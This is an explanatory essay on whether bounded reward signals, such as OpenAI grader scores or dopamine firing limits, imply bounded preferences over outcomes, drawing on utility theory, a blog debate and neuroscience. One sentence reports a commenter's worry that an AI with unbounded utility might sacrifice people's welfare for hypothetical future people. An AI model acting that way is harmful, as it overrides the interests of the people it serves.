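# Why bounded reward signals need not yield bounded preferences over world outcomes

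## What it means for a reward, a total of rewards or a preference to be bounded

A single reward, a total of rewards or a preference over outcomes can be bounded, and a limit on one is not automatically a limit on the others. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the scores often lie within a fixed range. Brains also learn from rewards, and their responses level off as the rewards grow. These limits on the signal do not by themselves give an agent bounded preferences, which would make it stop caring about more once an outcome reached a certain size.

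A training service from the AI company OpenAI uses bounded rewards. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, describes a grader as code or a second model that assesses a model's answer, typically against a reference answer, and returns a grade between 0 and 1. If a grading model outputs a number outside the permitted range, the software clips it to fit. The grade then serves as the reward in training, which, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, samples many answers, chooses the best ones and changes the model gradually. OpenAI is retiring these graders, but this does not affect the example. Suppose that a system trained this way must later choose between a plan that saves a billion lives and one that saves a trillion. Must it be indifferent between them because none of its answers ever earned more than 1?

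### Five things that could have a limit

A *reward signal* is the number, or in a brain the response, that a learning process uses to change behaviour. Each reward is a brief event in the learner that changes it slightly. A bound on the reward signal limits the size of any single reward.

A *hedonic response* is how good or bad something feels to the one who experiences it. It differs from a reward signal, since a grade of 1 is a reward signal whether or not the model that receives it feels anything. People easily confuse the two because they can occur together. A diner who enjoys a meal and goes back to the restaurant has probably had both the pleasure and a signal that made the return visit more likely. Pleasure also need not be all that someone cares about, so a person whose pleasure has an upper limit may still care about other things, such as how many strangers survive a flood.

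The *return* is the total reward over time, often with later rewards given less weight. Limiting each reward does not necessarily limit the return. An agent that earns 1 on each of a million steps has a return of a million, and if the steps never end, there is no largest return unless the lower weight on later rewards keeps the total finite. In the simplest use of a grader, a model gives one answer and receives one grade. The return is then that grade, so the limit of 1 also applies to the return.

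A *utility function* is a numerical summary of an agent's preferences over outcomes and gambles. Unlike a grade or a pleasure, it need not correspond to anything that happens inside the agent, and philosophers disagree about whether it ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes psychological realists, who hold that utility measures something real, such as strength of desire, from formalists, who regard it as a convenient way to represent preferences. Both camps accept an agent's preferences as evidence about its utility function, which is enough agreement for questions about boundedness.

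Many economists identify preferences with choice behaviour, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take them to be judgements that explain that behaviour. A *reflectively endorsed preference* is a judgement that the agent still stands by after examining it and the reasons for it. For example, someone may give the same sum to a disaster appeal whether there are a thousand victims or a hundred thousand, and may consider this a mistake on noticing it. Their endorsed preference for helping keeps getting stronger as the number of victims grows, even though their donations stay the same. The same encyclopedia entry mentions early work by Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen on whether decision theory can accommodate such preferences about preferences.

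Return and utility are the easiest pair to confuse, because reinforcement learning often treats them as one. The field's "reward hypothesis", due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which preferences would make this true. It starts with preferences over whole histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The usual conditions of utility theory are too weak to guarantee a reward that depends only on the latest step, so the paper adds the condition that putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that event. The utility of a history then equals the reward for its first event plus that factor times the utility of the rest. The result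 covers both an agent's own preferences and those of a designer who wants the agent to pursue some purpose. In both cases the argument derives a reward from preferences, so it does not establish what an agent will prefer after being trained on a given reward.

### Reading a utility function off choices between gambles

A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to construct the kind of utility function that matters here. Suppose that an agent prefers x to y and y to z. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, this ranking doesn't determine whether the agent prefers y for certain or a coin toss between x and z, because it contains no information about how much better x is.

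Arbitrary numbers that record only the ranking of outcomes cannot guide a choice between risks. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with another between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second toss's average to 5, so the second toss now ranks higher.

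We can solve this by using the agent's choices between lotteries to set the numbers. The same encyclopedia entry gives an example with three holidays, in which you like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Amsterdam gets a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as attractive to you as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If it were very small, Bangkok would be barely better than Amsterdam on your scale. Any other outcome ranked between Amsterdam and Cardiff gets its number in the same way.

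The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this procedure yields a consistent scale if the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any outcome that ranks between a better one and a worse one, some lottery over the better and the worse is exactly as good.
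- Independence: what two gambles have in common makes no difference to the choice between them. If you prefer an apple to a banana, then in an example from Bowling and colleagues you should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of p × u(x) over its possible outcomes x, where p is the probability of x.

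People do not always meet the four conditions. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's problem, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the shared 66% chance of $2,400 from both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people then prefer the 33% chance of $2,500. This pattern violates independence, and no utility function for money alone can reproduce it. Calling a person's utility bounded or unbounded is therefore an idealisation, as it is for any other agent that fails the four conditions.

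The set of outcomes matters as well. If there are only finitely many, one of them is best and utility has a ceiling trivially. Boundedness becomes a real question only when outcomes can keep growing, as the number of lives saved can in principle. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state the theorem for a countable set of outcomes, which allows for this. (Gambles with infinitely many possible prizes are another matter, and cause trouble for unbounded utility in particular.)

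### Why the units do not matter

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. With 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok's utility would have been 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The new function, u′ = 4u + 1, represents the same preferences. In general, multiplying a utility function by any positive number a and adding any constant b changes the expected utility of every gamble from E to aE + b, so whichever gamble had the higher expected utility still does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to reporting temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

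The permitted rescalings of a utility function u, which have the form au + b with a > 0, don't change whether it is bounded. If u never exceeds M, then au + b never exceeds aM + b, and if u has no ceiling, neither does au + b. Whether an agent's utility has a ceiling is therefore a fact about its choices.

The value of the upper bound on utility, by contrast, is a matter of notation. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a trillion raises a bound of 1 to a trillion but leaves its preferences unchanged. The maximum of 1 on a grader's scale therefore has no connection to a maximum of 1 on a utility scale, even though the number is the same. OpenAI could have used grades from 0 to 100, and that alone would not have made a model care about outcomes a hundred times as much.

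### A test that uses only choices

Choose a sure outcome s, a worse outcome b and a prize X that is better than s. Offer the agent either s for certain or a gamble that pays X with chance p and b otherwise. The agent is indifferent when p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(b) = u(s), which gives a break-even chance of

p = (u(s) − u(b)) / (u(X) − u(b)).

If utility has no ceiling, the break-even chance falls towards zero as the prize grows, because the denominator grows without limit. Any chance, however slight, is then worth taking for a large enough prize. If utility has a ceiling M, the break-even chance never falls below (u(s) − u(b)) / (M − u(b)), and at any smaller chance the agent keeps the sure outcome whatever the prize. The same difference appears in a gamble with a fixed 99% chance of the prize and the worse outcome b otherwise. An agent with bounded utility prefers some sure outcome to this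 gamble, however large the prize. If utility is unbounded above, then for any sure outcome, the agent will prefer the gamble if the prize is large enough.

Boundedness is easy to confuse with continuity, but it is a stronger property. Continuity requires only that, for each prize, the agent would decline some small enough chance of winning it, while boundedness requires a single chance small enough that the agent would decline it whatever the prize.

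Let n be the number of lives saved, and compare two utility functions, u(n) = n and u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k), where k is a fixed number of lives. The first grows at a constant rate without limit, while the second approaches 1 but never reaches it. Suppose two agents, each maximising the expected value of one of these functions, must choose between saving one billion people for certain and a 1-in-100 chance of saving a trillion, with nobody saved otherwise. The first agent takes the gamble because it saves ten billion lives on average, ten times as many as the sure option. The second agent, with k at one billion, takes the sure option because its utility is about 0.632, while the gamble's expected utility is about 0.01. No larger prize would change the second agent's choice, since the utility of any prize is below 1 and a 1-in-100 chance of it is therefore worth less than 0.01.

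For each prize, the table shows the lowest chance of winning it that an agent would accept in place of saving a billion lives for certain. It includes two larger values of k and a logarithmic function, ln(1 + n).

| Utility function | Prize of 10 billion | Prize of 1 trillion | Prize of 10³⁰ | As the prize grows without end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10⁻²¹ | falls to 0 |
| 1 − e^(−n/k), k = 1 billion | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 | stays at 0.632 |
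| 1 − e^(−n/k), k = 1 trillion | 0.100 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 | levels off at 0.0010 |
| 1 − e^(−n/k), k = 10³⁰ | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ | levels off at 10⁻²¹ |
| ln(1 + n) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 | falls to 0 |

Every agent in the table would rather save a trillion people than a billion if both were certain, because all five functions always rise with n. The functions therefore rank outcomes identically, and the agents differ only in the risks they would take. This partly answers the opening question about the two plans, even without settling what training does to preferences, because it shows that an agent with bounded utility need not be indifferent between a billion lives and a trillion. If k were only a million, the difference in utility between the two would be smaller than 10⁻⁴³⁴. The agent would still choose the trillion if it gave up nothing by doing so, but it would accept practically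 no extra risk to get it. True indifference requires a special kind of bounded function that goes completely flat, such as one that counts lives up to a billion and ignores the rest.

The logarithmic row shows that an agent can be cautious about gambles even though its utility is unbounded. Economists call someone risk-averse in resources if they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with a somewhat higher average because extra resources matter less and less to them. The logarithmic agent shows the same pattern with lives. It declines the 1-in-100 chance of a trillion lives, but because its utility is unbounded, a large enough prize, about 10⁹⁰⁰ lives, would lead it to accept.

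Utility can be unbounded without being infinite. Under u(n) = n, every number of lives has a finite value, but there is no largest value. An outcome of infinite value would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this about Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal life with God outweighs all earthly stakes.

A utility function can be bounded above but not below, so harms need to be checked separately from benefits. An agent with such a utility function would turn down a 1-in-100 chance of any benefit, however large, if its sure alternative was good enough. But it would give up almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe.

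### Where the curve flattens

The height of a bounded utility function's upper bound carries no information, so the important property is the function's *saturation scale*, which is how large outcomes must be before the function is nearly flat. The saturation scale is measured in the same units as the outcomes, such as lives or dollars, and rescaling utility doesn't change it. For the function 1 − e^(−n/k), k sets the saturation scale. The function has covered 63% of its range at n = k, 95% at n = 3k and more than 99% at n = 5k.

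Far below k, the curve is almost a straight line. At one hundredth of k, it lies about half a per cent under the line n/k. An agent with k at 10³⁰ would therefore treat any gamble over the lives of everyone now on Earth just as the agent with u(n) = n would, and an experimenter who offered it only gambles of that size could not detect the bound. Refusals can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an agent would decline a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large, to save one person for certain. Its utility is bounded, but the refusal establishes only that the agent values no outcome more than a million times as much as saving that one person.

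A reader's comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay in favour of bounded utility, turns this into an objection. The commenter argues that a ceiling at a practical figure looks rather like scope insensitivity, the tendency for feeling or willingness to pay to grow far less than what is at stake, and that nobody could tell a ceiling among unimaginably large numbers from no ceiling at all. The essay's writer replied by placing the ceiling above the best future they hope for, though not wildly above it. The commenter's alternatives leave out a middle range, as the agent with k at a trillion shows. It demands almost exactly the same odds as an agent with no ceiling before trading a certain billion lives for a chance at ten billion. For a chance at 10³⁰ lives, it still demands odds of about one in a thousand, where the agent with no ceiling would accept one in 10²¹.

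## The argument that a saturating brain must have bounded utility

Humans are a good first test of whether bounded rewards produce bounded preferences, because researchers can record the brain's reward responses directly. The argument has three steps:

1. The brain's reward responses have a ceiling.
2. Those responses are how the brain represents utility.
3. Human utility is therefore bounded, and so is the utility of any other agent that evolution or reinforcement learning has built.

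Readers argued about whether human utility is bounded in the comments on *Against Discount Rates*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates* dates the post to 21 January 2008 and summarizes its claim that we shouldn't care less about the future than about the present. The comments turned to whether designers could give an AI a bounded utility function. One commenter thought this could do unlimited damage if human utility is unbounded. Another feared that if people have mostly bounded utility, an AI with unbounded utility would sacrifice any amount of their welfare to create a wonderful future for hypothetical people. Both worries depend on whether human utility is bounded. One commenter, called the defender below, held that it is, and several critics disagreed.

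### The case for a ceiling

The first step is well supported. *Penny-wise, pound-foolish decisions explained by neurons' firing* (Bhandari, 2017) describes experiments in which monkeys chose between two juices while researchers recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. One set of neurons fired faster the more a monkey wanted apple juice, and another set did the same for grape juice. A house may be worth hundreds of thousands of times as much as an ice cream, but these neurons cannot fire faster than about 500 times a second. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) cites similar evidence from electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. The neurons there respond roughly in proportion to the stimulation up to a certain level, after which more has no further effect. The defender added that levels of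 dopamine and endorphins, chemicals involved in reward and pain relief, are limited, and that pain and drug-induced pleasure both reach a ceiling.

The second step also has serious supporters. Economists usually claim only that consistent choosers behave as if they were maximising utility. According to *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (2018), many neuroeconomists go further and hold that such people choose as they do because their brains encode subjective value in nerve impulses per second. Robson and Samuelson likewise treat utility maximisation as a chemically driven process in the brain, and assume that the resulting utilities lie between 0 and 1.

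If this literal view is right, the conclusion follows for humans. If a given outcome always produces the same firing rate, and a person picks whichever gamble has the highest average rate, then the firing rate is that person's utility function, and it never exceeds 500.

The defender also argued that human choices need only a small, finite range of utilities, and that a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, would be enough even for choices about numbers of people that take 256 bits to write down. The arithmetic is correct. Numbers of that length go up to about 10⁷⁷, or 256 doublings from 1, so a 16-bit code can give 256 levels to each doubling. Each level then stands for a number about 0.27% larger than the last, and the brain could tell apart any two death tolls that differed by more than that.

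This shows that a small code can cover a huge range, but that helps the defender less than it seems to, because the levels are only labels. If a brain multiplied the labels themselves by probabilities, it would treat gambles roughly as the logarithmic agent does, up to the largest number in the code. If it first converted each label back into a number of people, it would count every life equally over the same range. The number of bits limits how many values the brain can distinguish, but it doesn't determine how much worse one value is than another.

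The defender also saw no evolutionary pressure towards unbounded utility and no evidence that people have it, and so preferred the simpler hypothesis that utilities are finite, which matches the brain's known reward machinery. Scope insensitivity seemed to support this, since people whose utility flattens out should react weakly to increases in already large numbers. The defender thought that people who claim to have overcome scope insensitivity have only added a cultural layer on top of the same bounded function.

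Scope insensitivity is weaker evidence for bounded utility than this argument suggests, because a logarithmic function also flattens as numbers grow but has no ceiling. One critic thought scope insensitivity fits equally well with a brain that values options only relative to some default. At most, it supports the claim that people's responses grow slowly.

### Whether a finite brain can have a preference without limit

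Part of the disagreement came from confusing "unbounded" with "infinite". The defender thought unbounded utility would require the brain to represent infinite quantities, which seemed absurd for an organ of about 1,300 cubic centimetres. Critics replied that it would not, because utilities can all be finite and still have no upper limit, like the whole numbers.

A finite brain can also understand a rule that applies to every number. One critic's example was f(x) = 3x. Someone who understands it can triple any number without storing the answers in advance, although longer numbers take more time.

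Another critic applied this to preferences. They might feel equally distressed about the torture of two different, unimaginably large numbers of people, but they would still choose the smaller number if they had to. They could state this preference as a short general rule, that fewer people being tortured is better if everything else is equal, which covers infinitely many pairs of numbers.

As the defender objected, some mechanism in a finite brain must still make the decision, but it doesn't need a separate level of distress for each number. To find the smaller of two written numbers, a person can compare their lengths and, if those match, compare the first digits that differ. The same few steps work for numbers of any length that the person has time to read.

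The remaining difficulty is that some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. The defender added that if people needed a machine to handle such numbers, the resulting preferences would no longer be human. *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) develops the underlying worry into a more careful argument based on physics. It argues that value matters only through choices, that physical beings must represent any value they act on, and that the reachable universe has room for only finitely many representations. The paper also considers floating-point numbers, which computers use to store very large quantities approximately. These cover larger values than ordinary whole numbers stored in the same space, but only by rounding. No code with a fixed number of bits can include a larger number without losing the exact value of some smaller one.

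The reply from finite rules has a real limit, because knowing the rule f(x) = 3x does not enable a brain to distinguish infinitely many values. But the limit is extremely high and has nothing to do with dopamine. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the Milky Way could store about 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to write a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits, and that its mass equals that of about 4 × 10⁴⁰ people. Someone could value each of those lives equally, and the total would still be finite because the number of people is limited, not because they cared less about each additional person.

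Critics tried to avoid the problem of unreadable numbers by introducing Omega, an imaginary all-knowing being. Omega will kill either n or 2n people and lets you choose, but n is so large that Omega could not define it for you within your lifetime. You can still choose n, because you know it is smaller than 2n.

The defender answered that a brain could make this choice with only a few bits of utility, since it needs only the idea that more deaths are worse. This is correct, because a ranking of outcomes is compatible with both bounded and unbounded utility. The rule about torture covers infinitely many cases, but it also only ranks outcomes, and a rule has to cover gambles to express unbounded utility.

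### The choice between n deaths and a near-certainty of 2n

The critic who proposed the Omega case therefore added a choice between n certain deaths and a gamble, with a 99.999% chance that 2n people die and a 0.001% chance that nobody does. The gamble nearly doubles the expected number of deaths, from n to 1.99998n, so someone who minimises expected deaths will always choose the n certain deaths.

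Let D(n) be the disutility of n deaths, meaning how bad they are on the agent's utility scale, with D(0) = 0. The agent chooses the certain deaths when

D(n) < 0.99999 × D(2n).

Suppose that D rises towards a ceiling M. The right-hand side can never exceed 0.99999M, but the left-hand side approaches M. For all large enough n, the left-hand side is therefore greater and the agent prefers the gamble. This holds for every bounded disutility function that rises with the number of deaths. Once n deaths are almost as bad as anything can be, another n deaths make so little difference that even a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving everyone outweighs them.

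For D(n) = 1 − e^(−n/k), we can find the exact point at which the preference changes. Write x for e^(−n/k). Then D(n) is 1 − x and D(2n) is 1 − x², which equals (1 − x)(1 + x). The agent is indifferent when

1 − x = 0.99999 × (1 − x)(1 + x).

Dividing both sides by 1 − x gives 1 = 0.99999 × (1 + x), so x is about 0.00001. Since x = e^(−n/k), n is k times the natural logarithm of 100,000, or about 11.5k. If k is a million deaths, the agent accepts the gamble once n exceeds about 11.5 million.

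Other functions give very different results:

| Disutility of n deaths | Does it have a ceiling? | The agent prefers the gamble when n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−n/k) | yes | about 11.5k |
| n/(n + k) | yes | about 50,000k |
| ln(1 + n) | no | a number about 30,000 digits long |
| n | no | no number: it always prefers the certain deaths |

Accepting the gamble at some enormous n wouldn't prove that a person's utility is bounded, because the logarithmic agent also accepts it eventually and its disutility is unbounded. But if a person who maximises expected utility refuses the gamble at every n, their utility must be unbounded. Each refusal means that D(2n) is at least 1.00001 times D(n), so D grows without limit as n keeps doubling. That growth could still be extraordinarily slow, since at the minimum rate the death toll would have to double about 69,000 times before its disutility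 doubled.

The critic's case therefore shows that nobody can have a bounded disutility and also refuse the gamble at every n. The defender didn't dispute the algebra, but repeated that a human brain cannot handle the numbers involved and regarded Omega as an illegitimate way to introduce them.

Real choices could easily fail to reveal a ceiling. About eight billion people are alive, so 2n cannot exceed eight billion and n cannot exceed four billion. Anyone whose disutility followed the exponential curve with k above about 350 million would refuse every version of the gamble that could arise on Earth today.

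### Why the second step carries the argument

Robson and Samuelson accept that the brain's chemistry limits how strong a feeling can be, but they find that this limit alone causes no difficulty. In their model, evolution favours agents that maximise their fitness z, roughly their reproductive success. An agent with the utility function A + Bz would do this, and B can be small enough that every achievable level of fitness fits between 0 and 1. Like any rescaling of utility, this leaves the agent's choices unchanged. A brain could map a large range of death tolls onto its firing rates in the same way, so we cannot infer from a ceiling of 500 impulses a second how many deaths it takes to reach it.

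The limit matters once Robson and Samuelson also assume that agents make mistakes when two utilities are too close together. Suppose a brain spread 65,536 levels evenly over the range from no deaths to the death of everyone now alive. Each level would cover more than 120,000 lives, so the brain could not reliably tell one death from a thousand. In the model, evolution avoids most such mistakes by making utility steep over the range of decisions the agent is most likely to face and fairly flat elsewhere.

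This gives the defender a better argument than the one from dopamine levels. Our ancestors never had to choose between a billion lives and a trillion, so we might expect human utility to be nearly flat at that scale. However, the argument applies only to choices that people make by comparing these feelings, and Robson and Samuelson give reasons to doubt that all choices work this way. They distinguish decision utility, which determines what someone chooses, from experienced utility, the reward that follows. For example, people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, but Californians are no happier than anyone else. In their model, both kinds of utility lie between 0 and 1 because they assume that brain chemistry produces both. But they leave open whether anticipated utility is a feeling or "a purely intellectual calculation of future hedonic utilities".

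If it can be a calculation, the second step fails for at least some choices. Suppose someone faced with Omega's gamble multiplies 2n by 0.99999, sees that the result is larger than n and chooses the certain deaths. The neurons involved can't exceed their maximum firing rates, but they don't need to, because the person can compare the numbers by arithmetic without any neuron firing in proportion to the deaths at stake. One critic described the mistake as confusing a map with the territory, since a description of someone's choices can be unbounded even if nothing in the person's brain is.

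The third step's extension to other agents has the same weakness. Another critic pointed out that every intelligent system has feedback signals, but that equating them with utility is a substantive claim about how a particular system works. The claim is true of some AI programs by design. For any other agent, whether it evolved or learned by reinforcement, it needs separate evidence.

None of this shows that human utility is unbounded. Someone who sincerely says they would refuse Omega's gamble at every n has stated a rule that no bounded utility function satisfies, but people don't always follow the rules they state. If they really had to choose, the same person might take the small chance of saving everyone. Their rule would then be a poor predictor of their choices, even though it accurately reported what they endorse.

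Small cases cannot settle the matter either. The defender observed that pain may seem proportional to the number of lashes at first but stops being so as the lashes continue. A critic appealed to proof by induction, in which a claim holds for every number if it holds for the first and always carries over from one number to the next. It is hard to show that the claim always carries over. An agent with disutility 1 − e^(−n/k) refuses the gamble at 1 death, at 2, at 4 and at every further doubling until n passes 11.5k, and its earlier refusals give no sign of the change. The defender's own evidence is limited in the same way, since a response that flattens between a thousand and a hundred thousand victims may or may not keep rising after that.

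## How a limited signal can track a quantity without limit

One of the defender's critics suggested how limited dopamine could support unlimited preferences. Suppose that when a person moves to a situation they prefer, their dopamine rises for a while and then returns to its usual level. Moving to a still better situation could then produce the same brief rise again. The number of possible improvements would be unlimited even though each rise was limited. The critic offered this as a hypothetical, but it is close to the standard scientific account of what dopamine neurons do.

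### A ceiling on surprise

On the standard account, dopamine neurons respond to the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz, 2005) demonstrated this with monkeys that had learned to expect 0.15 ml of juice after seeing a particular image. The neurons did not react when 0.15 ml arrived, but they fired more when 0.5 ml arrived and less when 0.05 ml did. The image also made them fire, because it was the first sign that juice was coming.

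Reinforcement learning has a formula for this. Let V(s) be a learner's estimate of the total reward still to come in situation s. If the learner then receives a reward r and finds itself in situation s′, the prediction error is

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s),

leaving aside any lower weight on later rewards. The learner corrects its estimate by adding αδ to V(s), where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

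The error δ can be small however large V is. An improvement from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001 gives an error of 1, and so does an improvement from 2 to 3. An upper limit on δ therefore restricts how fast the estimate can rise, but not how high it can go. Suppose δ can never exceed 1, α is 0.1, and the learner always receives a reward of 1,000,000. Each experience adds at most 0.1 to an estimate that starts at 0, so the estimate reaches the right value after about ten million experiences.

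Gambles are harder to learn. Suppose the same learner, with its errors cut off at 1 and −1, has a 1% chance of receiving 1,000,000 and otherwise receives nothing. A win raises its estimate by about 0.1 however large the prize is, while a loss lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value. These effects balance when the estimate is about 0.01, although the gamble is worth 10,000 on average. A prize of a trillion would leave the estimate at 0.01. A learner with limited errors on a fixed scale can therefore track a guaranteed reward of any size, but not the average value of a gamble with a huge prize.

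Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) dispute the standard account. They found that stimulating or suppressing dopamine neurons changed how forcefully animals acted but did not affect their learning, and concluded that these neurons adjust the strength of motivated behaviour. If they are right, a ceiling on dopamine limits how vigorously an animal acts, which is even less like a limit on what it values than a ceiling on prediction errors would be. Other recent work supports the prediction-error account. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes experiments on mice by Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard, in which stimulating one type of neuron in the striatum produced a burst in the dopamine neurons and then a delayed dip. This combination approximates the subtraction in the prediction-error formula, and it appeared even in untrained mice.

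### Neurons that change their scale

A limited signal handles large quantities better if its scale can stretch. In another of their experiments, Tobler and colleagues showed a monkey three images, each signaling an even chance of juice or nothing. The amount of juice was 0.05 ml for one image, 0.15 ml for another and 0.5 ml for the last. The largest reward was ten times the smallest and caused a prediction error ten times as large, yet the 57 neurons responded almost identically to all three rewards.

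When the same three volumes arrived without warning, though, 43 of 55 neurons fired more for the largest than for the smallest. The images changed the neurons' sensitivity, so that each extra millilitre had less effect after an image that predicted a wide range of outcomes than after one that predicted a narrow range. In the other monkey, 0.15 ml could even raise activity when the alternative was 0.05 ml and lower it when the alternative was 0.5 ml.

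Tobler and colleagues explain this as a way to avoid repeating information. By the time the juice arrives, the brain already knows roughly how much to expect and how much the amount varies, so the neurons can use their limited range to signal what is new. Their earlier response to the images still carries information about absolute size, since it rose with the average volume each image predicted.

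Later experiments suggest that the scale adapts less quickly and less completely than this. In *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016) scanned people as they guessed the size of upcoming rewards. Brain responses rose more steeply with the prediction error when the rewards varied less, as in the monkeys, but in the midbrain this adjustment took time to develop. In *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024) worked out how a population of neurons should divide up the range of rewards if it can use only a limited number of impulses. Their theory predicts steeper responses when rewards cluster more tightly, and 31 of 40 neurons recorded in monkeys showed this.

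Individual neurons also differ, so a population can carry information that no single neuron does. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes a study of mice in which some dopamine neurons responded more to unexpectedly large rewards and others more to disappointments. Some also responded more to immediate rewards than to delayed ones. Together, the neurons represented how large a reward might be and when it might come. They adapted when rewards usually came late, but those that had been more responsive to unexpectedly large rewards remained so relative to the rest.

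### Averaging before or after squashing

A simple formula reproduces the main effect. Let v be the value of an outcome, m the value that is normal in the context and k the typical spread around it, and let the response be

tanh((v − m)/k),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that never leaves the range from −1 to 1. In a context with m = 10 and k = 5, an outcome worth 15 gives tanh(1), or about 0.76. In a context with m = 1,000,000 and k = 500,000, an outcome worth 1,500,000 also gives 0.76. The response alone cannot distinguish the two outcomes. But a brain that still has m and k can recover the value by running the formula backwards:

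v = m + k × artanh(response),

where artanh undoes tanh. Since artanh(0.76) is about 1, this gives 10 + 5 = 15 in the first context and 1,000,000 + 500,000 = 1,500,000 in the second.

Whether an agent with such responses has bounded utility depends on what it averages when it compares gambles. Suppose it must choose between a certain 10 and a gamble with a 10% chance of 1,000 and a 90% chance of nothing. The table compares three ways of deciding.

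| What the agent averages | Certain 10 | 10% chance of 1,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses on a fixed scale, m = 0 and k = 10 | 0.762 | 0.100 | the certain 10 |
| Responses on a scale stretched to fit the prize, m = 500 and k = 500 | −0.753 | −0.609 | the gamble |
| Values recovered from the responses | 10 | 100 | the gamble |

If an agent always averages responses on the same fixed scale, the squashing function is its utility function. Its utility is therefore bounded, and it takes the certain 10 however large the prize becomes. An agent that first recovers the values from the responses and then averages them can count every unit equally, so its utility can be unbounded.

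The agent in the middle row never recovers the values, and its responses stay between −1 and 1, but it still takes the gamble. If m and k are always half the prize, the lowest chance it would accept falls roughly in inverse proportion to the prize, as it does for an agent with no ceiling. However, its preference between the same two options depends on the scale it is using, and a third option that stretched the scale could reverse its choice, so no single utility function, bounded or unbounded, describes this agent.

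The best evidence that animals average after squashing, rather than before, comes from Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*. They offered two monkeys choices between guaranteed amounts of juice and coin-toss gambles, found the guaranteed amount that was as attractive as each gamble, and used these amounts to build a utility function for volumes from 0.1 to 1.2 ml. Both monkeys liked risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large, so their utility rose slowly at first, fastest in the middle and then more slowly again.

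The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The neurons responded about twice as strongly to the better outcome of the middle gamble (effect size 1.4) as to that of the small gamble (0.7) or the large one (0.6). The better outcome was always 0.15 ml above the gamble's average, so neurons that responded to the error in millilitres would have reacted equally to all three. Responses to unexpected juice also closely followed each monkey's utility curve.

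Stauffer and colleagues next fed these responses into a simulated learner. It faced two gambles that averaged 0.65 ml each, one giving 0.1 or 1.2 ml and the other 0.5 or 0.8 ml. The learner came to value the riskier gamble more, as the monkeys did in their own choices. Averaging the neurons' responses was therefore enough to reproduce the expected utility that the monkeys' choices revealed. Unlike the neurons in the 2005 experiment, these neurons did not adapt to each gamble, possibly because the amounts covered a larger range.

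The defender is right about utility if brains learn all values this way and on a fixed scale. But the experiment covered only a twelvefold range of juice amounts, and utility was still rising at the largest. The 0 and 1 at the ends of the utility scale are only a choice of units. Stauffer and colleagues also note that their data cannot show that dopamine neurons are the original source of the brain's utility functions, and that the brain may compute some values on the spot instead of learning them by trial and error.

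### Happiness as a moving measure

The same reasoning applies to hedonic responses. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that evolution tuned to help people choose between actions. In their model, a forager chooses an action. The action and luck determine the amount of fruit collected, y, which in turn determines the forager's happiness, V(y). As in Robson and Samuelson's model, happiness ranges from 0 to 1, and the forager cannot tell two actions apart if the average levels of happiness they produce are too close. Rayo and Becker ask which function V would lead the forager to collect the most fruit.

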